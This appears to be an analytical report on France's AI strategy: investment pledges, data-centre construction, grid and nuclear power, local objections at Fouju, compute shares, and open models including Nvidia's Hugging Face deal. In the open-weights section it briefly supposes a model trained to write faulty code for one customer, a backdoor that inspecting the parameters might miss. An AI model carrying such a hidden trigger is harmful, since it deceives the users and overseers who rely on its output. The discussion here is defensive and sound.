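Macron has hosted the Choose France summit since 2018, and the 2025 edition brought pledges of €40.8 billion. On 1 June 2026 the government announced 71 projects worth €93 billion, as listed in Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. Brookfield and the Japanese group SoftBank pledged more than half of that sum. SoftBank plans to spend €45 billion on 3.1 gigawatts of data centres in northern France by 2031, and might later extend this to 5 gigawatts and €75 billion.

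Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gives a larger total for AI alone than the government's €93 billion for all pledges. The two totals can be reconciled by counting SoftBank's pledge differently. With SoftBank at €45 billion and Brookfield at €10 billion, the pledges that Reuters lists add up to about €88 billion, of which €81.5 billion is for AI. Brookfield's headline figure was €30 billion, but €20 billion of that dated from February 2025. This leaves about €5 billion for the many smaller projects, which fits the official total well. Counting SoftBank at its maximum of €75 billion instead raises the AI pledges to €111.5 billion, which fits Chang's figure.

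In *Choose France 2026*, Nachez calls the €93 billion total a sum of maximum scenarios, in which only SoftBank's first €45 billion is firm. Many of the other pledges are indeed "up to" figures, but the official total is too small to include SoftBank's conditional €30 billion, so it is somewhat more cautious than he suggests. Chang reports that officials and investors have warned that grid connections and permits could delay the projects, so even firm money can take a long time to arrive.

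The €93 billion and the €109 billion are at best intentions with different deadlines, so their sum of over €200 billion does not measure what France has attracted. The sum may also count some money twice, because MGX and Bpifrance's second campus, worth €7.5 billion, could be part of the Emirati pledge of 2025. Such totals are easily inflated. At a French-only edition of the summit on 23 November 2026, companies presented projects worth €42.5 billion, but only €14.9 billion was new, according to Xinhua's *France : 14,9 milliards d'euros de nouveaux investissements annoncés* (2026). The largest project was a €9.5 billion renovation of the Paris airports.

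The pledges don't seem to cover the same things. SoftBank's first phase works out at about €15 billion per gigawatt, and a plan by the Emirati firm Phoenix at about €8 billion. The Dutch company Nebius expects to spend more than €33 billion per gigawatt, in line with the French presidency's estimate for the first Emirati campus. Differences in construction costs can hardly explain a fourfold gap, so some investors are probably counting only land, buildings and power, while others include the chips. If so, the cheaper projects will need a second, larger round of spending before they can run any AI, and much of that money would probably go to Nvidia.

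Large sums also bring few permanent jobs. SoftBank expects about 900 people to operate its sites, which is at least €50 million of investment per job. franceinfo's *Cela ne fait pas une dynamique industrielle* (2026) reviewed the summits since 2018 and found that the promises had grown but their effect on the economy, especially employment, was more modest. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Macron's offer as "built on other people's billions". That is fair, but outside funding has an advantage for the taxpayer because SoftBank and Brookfield will bear most of the loss if demand for AI disappoints.

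### Buying and using AI

A government can also build up an industry by buying from it. When Lecornu announced the €655 million, he promised a single "sovereign" chatbot for about a million state employees. He also said that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, would replace the American data analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. He explained that "we cannot accept new strategic dependencies" in digital technology. Four months later, Macron welcomed Nvidia's money. The two positions are compatible if the government worries most about who handles its secrets, since Palantir's software works directly on intelligence data and a chip supplier normally doesn't see that data.

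Such purchases are still the exception. Public purchasing equals about 15% of Europe's GDP, but many of the digital services that public bodies use come from outside Europe, as a deputy told a minister at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The Senate report *L'entreprise 5.0* (Michallet and Garnier, 2026) calls French public purchasing too timid. Members of an Assemblée nationale inquiry quoted a similar but broader finding by state auditors, that France's stated ambition for digital sovereignty "struggles" to become reality.

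Until recently the state bought little AI. From 2023 the national strategy had no money for AI in public services, and the Cour des comptes found that the administration had fallen behind. But Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026), in a report by three state inspectorates, estimate that up to 40% of public employees may already be using AI tools without official supervision. The new chatbot therefore also has a defensive purpose, which is to give officials an approved alternative to the services many of them already use and their employers have not checked.

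In French companies too, informal use has spread quickly while official progress has been slow. When the government launched its "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") plan in July 2025, it said 13% of small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI. Its targets for 2030 are adoption by 80% of those firms, half of the very smallest and all large groups. Michallet and Garnier report that use among small firms nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but that 32% of them did not intend to use AI soon.

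State support did little to cause that growth. The budget for IA Booster, the strategy's only scheme to help companies adopt AI, fell from €25 million to €10 million before the scheme got under way. About 700 firms paid for its diagnosis of where AI could help them, and about 120 went on to the next stage. France has 159,000 small and medium-sized firms, so the scheme reached fewer than one in 200. Yet Microsoft researchers cited by the Cour des comptes place France among the five countries where AI use is most widespread, which suggests that individuals took it up without much help.

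More adoption would make French firms more competitive, if the senators are right that strategic users gain 20% to 40% in productivity on key tasks. It would not necessarily make France more sovereign. A bakery that subscribes to an American chatbot counts as much toward the government's 2030 target as one that chooses Mistral. Michallet and Garnier observe that French companies already depend heavily on American digital tools.

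### Is it an "own path"?

Euronews described France as carving its own path, in contrast to the United States and China. Some of the differences are real, but others are mainly a matter of size.

In the United States, large companies pay for the build-out. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, mainly on data centres, according to eWeek's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon Plan $650 Billion AI Spending Push* (2026). At that rate, they spend as much in under five hours as the French strategy committed in an average year between 2023 and 2025. This compares private construction with a public research budget, but no French company could invest on anything like that scale. In China, the state and the funds it controls mobilise tens of billions of dollars, by the deputy's estimate in the Assemblée nationale.

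The most important real difference is France's reliance on foreign capital. American companies own most of the AI infrastructure in the United States, and Chinese companies and public bodies own most of it in China. SoftBank, Brookfield and Abu Dhabi would own much of the new capacity in France. The government can supervise and tax them, but it will not decide who rents their machines. This mix of owners gives France some protection, because Japanese, Canadian and Emirati owners are less exposed to orders from Washington than Amazon or Microsoft would be. However, most of them are likely to buy their chips from the same supplier.

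Foreign ownership and imported chips also reduce what the French economy gains. Insee (2026), the national statistics office, found that business investment in digital services and infrastructure explained a third of American growth in 2025. A data centre in Dunkirk would boost the French economy much less per euro invested, because national accounts subtract imports and the profits would go abroad.

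France's computing capacity differs from America's in scale. Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, calculated that France would need 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028 to have a tenth of American AI capacity, in proportion to the size of its economy. SoftBank's plan would come close to that by itself if fully built, but not by 2028. A more ambitious goal, 16% of the world's AI computing power by 2030, would take 20 gigawatts and cost €250–300 billion, more than twice the €109 billion. Business France boasts in its press kit that AI takes 30% of French venture capital, against 28% in the United States, but the French share amounted to only €1.9 billion in 2024.

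Open models set France apart from the leading American developers, which keep their best models closed, but not from China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish open-weight models. The French government presents open source as a national strength and names Mistral and Hugging Face as examples.

Regulation sets France apart from the United States and China, but the rules are mostly European. France applies the EU's AI Act, which sets obligations according to risk. The United States has no comparable federal law, and China combines AI rules with political control of content. At the Paris summit, about 60 countries, including China, adopted a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

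France's boldest claim to a separate path is that it could focus on applying AI well in industry, health and public services. Philippe Baptiste, the research minister, told HEC Paris, a business school, that France could not simply copy "hard and pure generative AI", because it would "probably hit a wall" in competition with the United States and China. He also argued that the present approach uses too much energy to be sustainable. Focusing on applications is a sensible choice for a country with good engineers and little capital, and Nvidia's stakes in Doctolib and Entalpic fit that choice. But China is also pursuing this through its "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy.

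French spending hasn't followed this reasoning very closely. The second phase of the strategy, whose stated aim was to spread AI through the economy, allotted 1% of its budget to adoption by companies and nothing to adoption by public services. Meanwhile, Macron has courted investors for the kind of giant data centres that worried Baptiste. The new chatbot and Osez l'IA are steps towards an applied strategy, but the funding started well after France began describing one.

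### Before the 2027 election

France elects a president in April 2027, and Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. SoftBank's first phase runs until 2031, so his successor will have to secure the electricity and permits for projects that Macron announced.

Michallet and Garnier, both of the conservative party Les Républicains, want the state to do more. They propose a sovereign fund to stop promising companies from leaving and would treat some contracts for AI services as matters of defence and security. They wrote their report for a Senate committee on business whose vice-presidents include Socialists, Communists and Greens, which suggests that buying French has some appeal on the left too, though these parties may not accept every proposal. The far-right National Rally had only a handful of senators, so the report is a poor guide to its position. The deputy who questioned the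 government in the Assemblée nationale also asked whether a strategy with €2.5 billion of public money was credible. These critics all complain that the state has put too little of its own money and purchasing power behind French autonomy in AI, but none objects to the aim itself.

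## Computing capacity in France

Mistral seems to operate the largest AI installation of any French company, which needs roughly 44 megawatts. At the Choose France summit in June 2026, investors promised data centres that would add about 10 gigawatts, according to Chang, or more than 200 times as much. Nearly all the capacity that ministers talk about therefore does not exist yet.

### From a pledge to a working data centre

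A data centre developer first needs land, preferably flat, away from houses and close to a high-voltage line. The French government offers investors "turnkey" sites that it has identified. One is at Bosquel, a village in the Somme, where the cloud company Fluidstack planned to spend about $10 billion. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Fluidstack has since chosen to concentrate on the United States. Less than three months after that article, *SoftBank investira 75 milijardi evra u izgradnju francuskih data centara* (2026) listed Bosquel among the first three sites of SoftBank's plan, along with Dunkirk and Bouchain. Fluidstack's pledge, part of the €109 billion pledged in 2025, and SoftBank's, part of the 2026 total, may well be for the same site.

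Converting an old factory into a data centre can be quicker than building on a new site. A disused plant already has roads, level ground and often an industrial power connection. Few neighbours object to replacing one. The Dutch company Nebius is converting a former Bridgestone tyre plant at Béthune, and Mestayer (2026), in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center*, reported in late October that the first 60 megawatts would open in December.

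The power connection is usually the slowest step. A campus of several hundred megawatts has to connect directly to the national transmission network. The network operator, RTE, checks whether its lines can carry the load, reserves capacity, and builds a substation and sometimes new lines. Applicants queue, and some hold reservations for projects they will never build. A data hall can be built in a year or two, but a new high-voltage line can take much longer. In November 2026 SoftBank obtained fast-track status for a 1.3-gigawatt French project, according to a one-line item on the Chinese site 东方财富网, *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026). Fast-tracking shortens the procedures but not the time needed to make and install the transformers.

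Then the developer has to pay for the chips. Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) in March 2026 to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about $60,000 each. Because the chips age quickly, banks that lend against them want to know who will rent them, so developers often look for customers before they have any computing capacity to offer.

Mistral received its hardware fairly quickly. According to Mistral AI's published timeline, procurement began in April 2025 and the first racks arrived in July, but the machines did not go into production until February 2026. Installing and testing the hardware, and writing the software that shares it among users, took the seven months in between. Huang said in Berlin that a new Nvidia module, which arrives in a box like a shipping container, would cut the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days. The module would not speed up projects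 that are waiting for a substation.

Cooling affects the design of the whole building. Nvidia packs 72 Blackwell GPUs into one cabinet, which gives off more heat than a hundred domestic electric heaters. Fans can't remove that much, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. An older data centre may need new pipework before it can take such machines. The operator Global Switch says its Paris site will host one of Europe's largest Blackwell installations, cooled mostly by liquid, according to Telecompaper's *Global Switch announces high-density Nvidia Blackwell deployment in Paris data centre*.

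Computing capacity also needs customers. The think tank interface describes two business models for a large GPU cluster. The owner can sign up an anchor customer, often a developer of frontier models, to keep the machines busy, or rent capacity on demand to many smaller clients. The first model works in the United States because most of the big developers are there. France has Mistral, but perhaps no other customer that could use a gigawatt of capacity.

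Fluidstack's withdrawal is the clearest French failure so far, and it resulted from a commercial choice. Chang's officials and investors expect the grid and permits to cause the next delays. This seems likely because most of the big projects have only now reached that stage.

### The main projects

The table shows computing capacity in France as of early December 2026. It includes public supercomputers, which are tiny compared with the other entries but matter for the question of suppliers.

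| Project | Owner | Funders | Chip maker | Planned power | Running now | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | Mistral (chips); Eclairion built the site | Seven banks, for the GB300 chips | Nvidia | 44 MW | At least part; no figure published | Mistral's cloud in production since February 2026 |
| Campus AI, Fouju | The project's partners | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia | Presumably Nvidia | 850 MW to 1.4 GW | None | First phase 2028 |
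| SoftBank, three northern sites | SoftBank | SoftBank | Undisclosed | 3.1 GW, perhaps 5 GW later | None | 2031 |
| Nebius, Béthune | Nebius | Nebius, €8 billion in total | Probably Nvidia | About 240 MW | First 60 MW due this month | December 2026 onwards |
| Data4, Escaudain | Data4 | Data4, €5 billion | Tenants' choice | 700 MW | None | Coming years |
| Sesterce, three sites | Sesterce | Undisclosed | Probably Nvidia | 850 MW | None reported | 2028 |
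| Jean Zay, near Paris | French state | Public | Nvidia | A few MW | In service | Since 2019 |
| Adastra, Montpellier | French state | Public | AMD | About 1 MW | In service | Since 2022 |
| Alice Recoque, Bruyères-le-Châtel | EU and French public bodies | Public | AMD | About 12 MW | None reported | Contract announced in 2025 |

Data4 expects a total capacity of 700 megawatts from four buildings, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. Like the cheaper pledges at Choose France, Data4's €5 billion investment can hardly include GPUs, so its tenants will have to supply their own.

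SoftBank will both build and operate its centres, according to Tech Times' *SoftBank Bets Up to €75 Billion on Nuclear-Powered AI Data Centers* (2026). It is also an investor in OpenAI and one of its customers, which makes OpenAI an obvious candidate to rent the machines. If OpenAI did, an American company would have most of the use of the centres in France.

Two of the three public machines are designed without Nvidia chips. Adastra has run on GPUs from Nvidia's American rival AMD since 2022. In 2025, AMD and the French manufacturer Eviden announced that they would supply Alice Recoque, France's first exascale computer, capable of at least 10¹⁸ precise calculations a second. French engineers can evidently build and run large systems on other chips. But much of the work on these machines is scientific simulation, such as climate modelling, and a research centre can take months to adapt its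 software, while a company with customers may not have that time.

Jean Zay is the supercomputer that French AI developers use most. Nvidia reports that two small French companies, LINAGORA and Pleias, have trained language models on it. Its last big extension added 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI counts one GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the 18,000 GB200s in the first phase of Mistral's cloud platform equal about 45,000 H100s, roughly thirty times the number added to Jean Zay in that extension.

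The European Union plans bigger public machines: 19 "AI Factories" with the power of up to 25,000 H100s each and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?*. (Nvidia uses the term "AI factory" more broadly.) Eight French companies have bid jointly to host a gigafactory. Mistral's first phase is larger than any planned AI Factory but less than half the size of a gigafactory. If the EU built all 24 sites at these sizes, they would equal about 975,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that a single American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, will equal 1.4 million once its second phase is complete.

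### How Mistral is paying for it

Mistral began by developing models and decided only in April 2025 to build its own cloud. It wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. One of its next sites is in Sweden, so not all of this capacity will be in France.

Shareholders have supplied most of the money so far. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, led Mistral's €1.7 billion round in September 2025. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The two rounds and the loan for the GB300s total about €5.4 billion in a year, some of which has to pay for research and salaries. According to Laurent, the lenders financing these American chips are the public bank Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit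 Agricole, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG.

At the French presidency's estimate of €30–50 billion per gigawatt, Mistral needs €6–10 billion for its 200 megawatts and five times as much for its gigawatt. It can't raise that much from shareholders alone without selling much of the company, and lenders will want proof of future income.

Mistral therefore started selling capacity in advance. On 11 August 2026 it introduced "European Compute Units", through which companies commit money now for access to machines that Mistral will build later. According to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026), customers sign for about five years with no early exit. The first five customers are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution.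 Mistral argues in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (Mistral AI, 2026) that buyers who pool their demand can support infrastructure that none of them could secure alone. This is sensible finance, and the buyers carry much of the risk if the buildings are late. These sales are weaker evidence of demand than they look, since ASML is a Mistral shareholder and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to a state that wants the project to succeed.

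Mistral's biggest known customer is the American company Microsoft, which agreed in July to use Mistral's GPUs in Europe for AI development and its own cloud services. *Microsoft Strikes 'Multi-billion Dollar' Deal for Mistral's AI Computing Power* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that the companies called the deal "multibillion dollar" but disclosed neither its exact value nor the amount of computing power. A contract of that size persuades banks to lend, and Mistral would own and operate the machines. But French hospitals and start-ups cannot use the GPUs while Microsoft is renting them, and the US CLOUD Act would still apply to data that Microsoft controls there.

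Mistral now lets other customers choose whether their requests run in Europe or in the United States. Even if they choose Europe, Mistral allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors that may be outside Europe. A customer with strict legal requirements would want to read the list of subcontractors.

### How much power the chips need

The power a data centre draws is roughly the number of chips, times the power per chip, times an overhead for cooling and electrical losses. Suppose that 18,000 chips need 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the surrounding computer, and that the overhead is 1.2:

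18,000 × 2 kW × 1.2 = 43,200 kW, or about 43 MW

The centre would use about 378 gigawatt-hours a year if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours. Real centres use less because their machines are sometimes idle.

The 2 kilowatts per GPU and the overhead factor of 1.2 are only illustrative. Epoch AI provides a better figure in its database of GPU clusters, where it estimates that 500,000 GB200s would need 1,201 megawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts each. The GPU itself draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts, so the estimate appears to include the processors, networking and cooling, and adding overhead would count them twice. At 2.4 kilowatts each, 18,000 GPUs would again need 43 megawatts. The results match by coincidence, because 2 × 1.2 is also 2.4, but the simple sum was about right.

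A larger uncertainty is what Nvidia meant by 18,000 "systems", the term used in both its June 2025 announcement and its later report. A Grace Blackwell unit can combine one central processor with two GPUs. If each system is such a unit, Mistral has 36,000 GPUs, which would need 86 megawatts and up to 757 gigawatt-hours a year. Epoch AI faced the same ambiguity with Fluidstack's plan for 500,000 chips in France.

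Some of the machines are probably outside Bruyères-le-Châtel, so the lower reading of 43 megawatts is an estimate for the first 18,000 chips wherever they are, even though it is close to the site's 44 megawatts. Laurent reports that the 44 megawatts is the power available for the computers once Mistral has added the 13,800 GB300s. If the site held both sets, 31,800 GPUs would share that power. Each would have less than 1.4 kilowatts, which is barely enough for the GPU alone and leaves almost nothing for the rest of the equipment.

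In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* named SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in the world. The database lists Colossus 2's second phase at 550,000 GPUs and 1,564 megawatts, 36 times the power of Mistral's first phase. These figures are estimates for the planned site, and the number of chips now running may differ. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, is due to reach 2.2 gigawatts in 2027, a year before the first phase at Fouju opens.

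The same calculation can be used to check announcements. Sesterce, a French cloud company, said it would install 500,000 GPUs with 600 megawatts of power in eastern France by 2028. That is 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, which leaves nothing for cooling. Epoch AI concluded that the two figures did not match, relied on the power figure, and lowered its estimate to 300,000 GPUs.

### Nuclear electricity

Macron's main argument to foreign investors is that France has plenty of low-carbon electricity. Its nuclear reactors generated about 360 terawatt-hours in 2024, two-thirds of the country's electricity, and France exported about 90 terawatt-hours more than it imported. Mistral's first phase would use less than half a per cent of that surplus. Fouju, at 850 megawatts, would use about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year, or about 8 per cent of it.

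If all the pledged data centres were built, they would draw ten gigawatts. Running all year, they would consume 88 terawatt-hours, almost the whole electricity surplus of 2024. France also wants electricity for cars, heat pumps and steelworks. Exporting the surplus earns money and often replaces power from gas or coal in neighbouring countries. A data centre in Dunkirk would emit little carbon by French accounting, but Germany or Italy might burn more gas as a result.

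An annual surplus of electricity doesn't guarantee enough power at every hour. French demand peaks on cold winter evenings because many homes have electric heating, and a data centre needs as much power then as on a spring night. Operators can reduce their load for a few hours if their contracts pay them to, but leaving a $60,000 chip idle is expensive. For most of the year, a data centre's steady demand suits nuclear reactors, which run most cheaply at constant output.

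Cheap power may be a smaller advantage than the investors suggest in their speeches. If French electricity cost €20 less per megawatt-hour than a rival country's, a 44-megawatt centre would save about €7.7 million a year, or about 1% of the €722 million Mistral borrowed for the 13,800 chips. A developer would gain far more from starting six months earlier. France's main attraction is that it might be able to connect a large site to the grid soon, so the queue for connections matters a great deal.

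*France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over who should benefit from France's cheap nuclear power. Mistral wants France to reserve it for European companies rather than sell it to American technology groups. The argument has some force, because grid connections are scarce and a site that Amazon takes is unavailable to Mistral. Eight days after Stan's article, however, Mistral announced its deal to let Microsoft use its European GPUs. The deal is consistent with Mistral's position if the aim is for European companies to own the data centres and take the profit, but much harder to reconcile with it if the aim is for them to get the computing.

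### Objections at Fouju

The €50 billion campus would stand 2.8 kilometres from Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau. It would have 11 buildings, each 20 metres high. The regional environmental authority, which gives advisory opinions on large projects, called the scale "extraordinary" and estimated that the campus would consume around 850 megawatts, according to *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an Agence France-Presse report in Terra Daily.

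France Nature Environnement's GreenVoice petition, *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, puts the consumption higher, at 1,400 megawatts, and compares it to the output of a whole nuclear power station. That is about the output of one large reactor, and French nuclear stations have at least two. Nvidia also gives the campus's size as 1.4 gigawatts. This may be the maximum for the finished campus, with 850 megawatts as the expected draw of the 11 buildings.

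The press report errs in the other direction. It equates 850 megawatts with 200,000 typical French homes, which would mean each home uses 37 megawatt-hours a year, several times what an ordinary household uses. The campus would use as much electricity in a year as well over a million homes.

The local group FNE 77 is more worried about pollution. The site would have 613 backup generators, which need regular testing, and 680 cooling systems. The group's head, Jean-François Dupont, fears the cooling systems could release the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS and warm the surrounding area in summer. He accepts that France needs data centres, "but not monsters like this one". Other residents object to years of building work and to the new housing that might follow. About 100 people held a protest picnic in May.

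Fouju's mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, replies that the other schemes proposed for the land would have brought more traffic, and that the data centre would otherwise have gone somewhere else. He also points to the tax revenue. The village spends 90% of its €650,000 budget on running costs, and the campus should bring in millions of euros a year, which could pay for pavements, a renovated school and home help. The backers also promise 300 to 500 jobs, which is at least €100 million of investment per job.

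The mayor's case is persuasive for the village but does little for people in the surrounding area, who would share the fumes and traffic, though perhaps not the taxes. He conceded the critics' point that nobody has a plan to reuse all the heat. Jean Zay supplies some of its heat to nearby buildings, but 850 megawatts is far more than a rural district could absorb, so the problem is partly due to building in the countryside. The low-carbon electricity addresses the complaint about climate better than the one about generators, which normally burn diesel.

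### Europe's 5%

When Huang spoke in Berlin, the Associated Press reported that Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% for the United States (*Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*, ABC News, 2026). Commentators have repeated both figures, which seem to come from different sources.

The 75% almost certainly comes from Epoch AI, whose *AI Supercomputers* estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. An AI supercomputer here is a group of processors that work together, include specialised AI chips and can support large-scale training or deployment. The estimate adds up how many calculations per second the clusters located in each country can perform, regardless of who owns or rents them, so an American company's cluster in Marseille counts as French.

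Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* states that its data will always miss some new clusters. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. If China has more computing capacity than the data show, the American share is somewhat too high.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate based on customs records of chip imports, which include chips in small, unannounced clusters. It still placed 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

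The 5% is harder to trace. The Associated Press gives no source for it. In November Fabrice Pothier, who runs the consultancy Rasmussen Global, gave "barely 5%" as his own estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Europe Accounts for Barely 5% of What Is Available, Pothier Says*. The number is possible. If the United States had 75% and China 15%, 10% remained for everybody else, and Europe could have had half of that. On the customs figures the remainder is 18%, which leaves room for a larger European share, although the Gulf states, Japan and others have been buying too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than the one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic.

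None of these sources gives a share for France, which Epoch AI calls "marginal". MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) has an index of cloud capacity that puts France at 7 against 100 for the United States. That index is a poor basis for estimating France's share because it measures ordinary cloud services, in which Europe lags much less. Taking 7% of the American share of 75% would give France about 5%, the estimated share for all of Europe, even though Britain and Germany score more than twice as high as France on the index.

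Chip counts give a rough estimate of Mistral's share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. China would then have had about 2 million, and if that was a tenth of the world's compute, the world had about 20 million. Mistral's 18,000 GB200s and 13,800 GB300s together equal nearly 100,000 H100s, or about 0.5% of the world total. World capacity has roughly tripled since the end of 2025, which reduces Mistral's share to less than 0.2%.

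Other companies besides Mistral also have GPUs in France. Scaleway rents out Blackwell chips, and American cloud companies do not publish how many GPUs they have in French data centres. France has about a seventh of Europe's economy, and a seventh of Europe's 5% share is 0.7%. France's share is therefore probably below 1%, though a large unannounced American cluster could change that estimate.

France's share of world capacity also falls whenever the country adds none. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continues, a campus that opens seven months late will open with half the share of world capacity it would have had on time.

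## Open models and the sale of Hugging Face

France probably has less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, but a French hospital can still download and use an open model that a foreign company spent months training on thousands of GPUs. The French government sees open models as a way to depend less on American AI companies. The main place to get them is Hugging Face, a platform with French founders that Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. If regulators approve the sale, the platform will belong to an American company that also sells AI chips.

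### Open weights and open source

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can run it. The developer of a fully open-source model also publishes the training code and the training data, or at least describes the data well enough for others to build something equivalent. Politicians and executives often call both "open source", and specialists disagree about which models qualify. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, published a definition that requires detailed information about the data but not the data themselves, since developers often can't lawfully pass on medical records or copyrighted books. Critics replied that nobody can really rebuild a model without its data.

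| What a country can do | Closed model, rented online | Open-weight model | Fully open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on its own machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect it | Only by questioning it | The parameters, but not the training behind them | The parameters, the code and usually the data |
| Adapt it | As far as the developer allows | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| Retrain it from scratch | No | No | Yes, with enough compute |

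A security agency that has a model's parameters can test the model in private for as long as it likes and record its internal computations as it answers. But the agency can't work out everything the model was trained on from the parameters. If someone had trained the model to write faulty code for one particular customer, the agency could easily miss the signs of it among billions of parameters.

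Adapting a model costs little. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a table of parameters with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. Engineers train two thin tables, one of 10,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 10,000, multiply them together and add the result to the original. The thin tables hold 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. A hospital could train them on its own medical reports with a few GPUs, and neither the reports nor the adapted model would have to leave its premises.

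Publishing a model's code and data does not reduce the computing bill for retraining it. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, one of the most open large models in Europe, on Nvidia chips and released it in 2025.

Full openness can also lower a model's quality, because the developer can't train on data it isn't allowed to share. LINAGORA trained its open-source model Lucie on Jean Zay and put a chatbot based on it online in January 2025. It withdrew the chatbot within days, after users shared its answers about the nutritional value of cows' eggs. LINAGORA said it had released an unfinished research project too early, so the episode isn't a fair test of what open-source models can do. But a ministry choosing a model for its staff will probably accept secret training data if the answers are better.

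Independence also depends on a model's licence. When Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025, the licence did not give individuals and companies based in the European Union the right to use them. A French company could have downloaded the files but could hardly have built a business on them. For most French users, then, a good open-weight model with a permissive licence offers the most useful kind of independence.

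### Why France and Nvidia both want open models

With open models, France can let others pay for training and spend its own money adapting the models for French hospitals, factories and courts. Open models also make it easier for public bodies to explain their decisions. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told Le Monde in 2024 that proprietary models are "black boxes" whose biases are hard to analyse (Ossowski, *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*). Ossowski adds that governments can host custom versions of open models locally and train them on sensitive data, but that their agencies would need much more expertise. The French administration had fallen behind in its own use of AI and would first have to hire or train many of the necessary experts.

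Nvidia gains from open models because someone who downloads one needs a machine to run it on, and that machine usually contains Nvidia's GPUs (Fortune, 2026). Closed models also create demand for chips, but the developer or its cloud company buys them, and those buyers have become uncomfortably powerful. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. They include Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, something a hospital or a car maker can't do.

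Ellerbroek thinks Nvidia wants to "commoditize other layers" of AI, making models and cloud services so cheap that more of the customer's money goes to the chip maker. In an invented example, a task costs a company €1 with a closed model, of which 60 cents pays the developer and 40 cents pays for computing. An open model saves the 60 cents but adds 10 cents for staff to run it, so the task costs 50 cents. If the company then runs three times as many tasks, its spending on computing rises from 40 cents to €1.20. Demand might grow much less than that, but many small users also tend to need more chips than one large service for the same work, because their machines stand idle at night, when a big cloud company can use its machines for other customers.

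France and Nvidia therefore both want cheap models, but France also wants cheap chips and Nvidia does not. Nvidia is not committed to openness on principle. *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief Colette Kress, now interim chief executive, said in August that it had invested nearly $50 billion in laboratories developing advanced models. Two developers of closed models, OpenAI and Anthropic, are among Nvidia's largest customers.

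### Mistral's models and its work with Nvidia

If the best open models came from France, French users who downloaded them would also depend less on foreign developers for the next version. Mistral has published the parameters of many of its models since 2023, but not their training data, and it has kept some models closed.

Mistral's last big open release of 2025, Mistral Large 3, did respectably. Mistral reported that the model, released in December, had entered the LMArena ranking in sixth place among open models. LMArena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which they prefer, so the ranking reflects pleasant style as well as correctness. Mistral Large 3 came second among open models that answer without first working through a long chain of reasoning. Most of the open models above it were Chinese, and the closed American models at the top of the full ranking were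 further ahead. A year-old ranking is a poor guide to the gap at the end of 2026, because models now go out of date within months.

According to CTech, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai offer models that rival leading American systems at tasks like writing code and cost less to run. Their rise has raised concern that some American companies could come to depend on Chinese models. Mistral has much less computing capacity than the American leaders, which probably explains part of the gap between them. But it can't explain all of it, because Chinese developers have had trouble buying the best chips and are still among the leaders in open-weight models.

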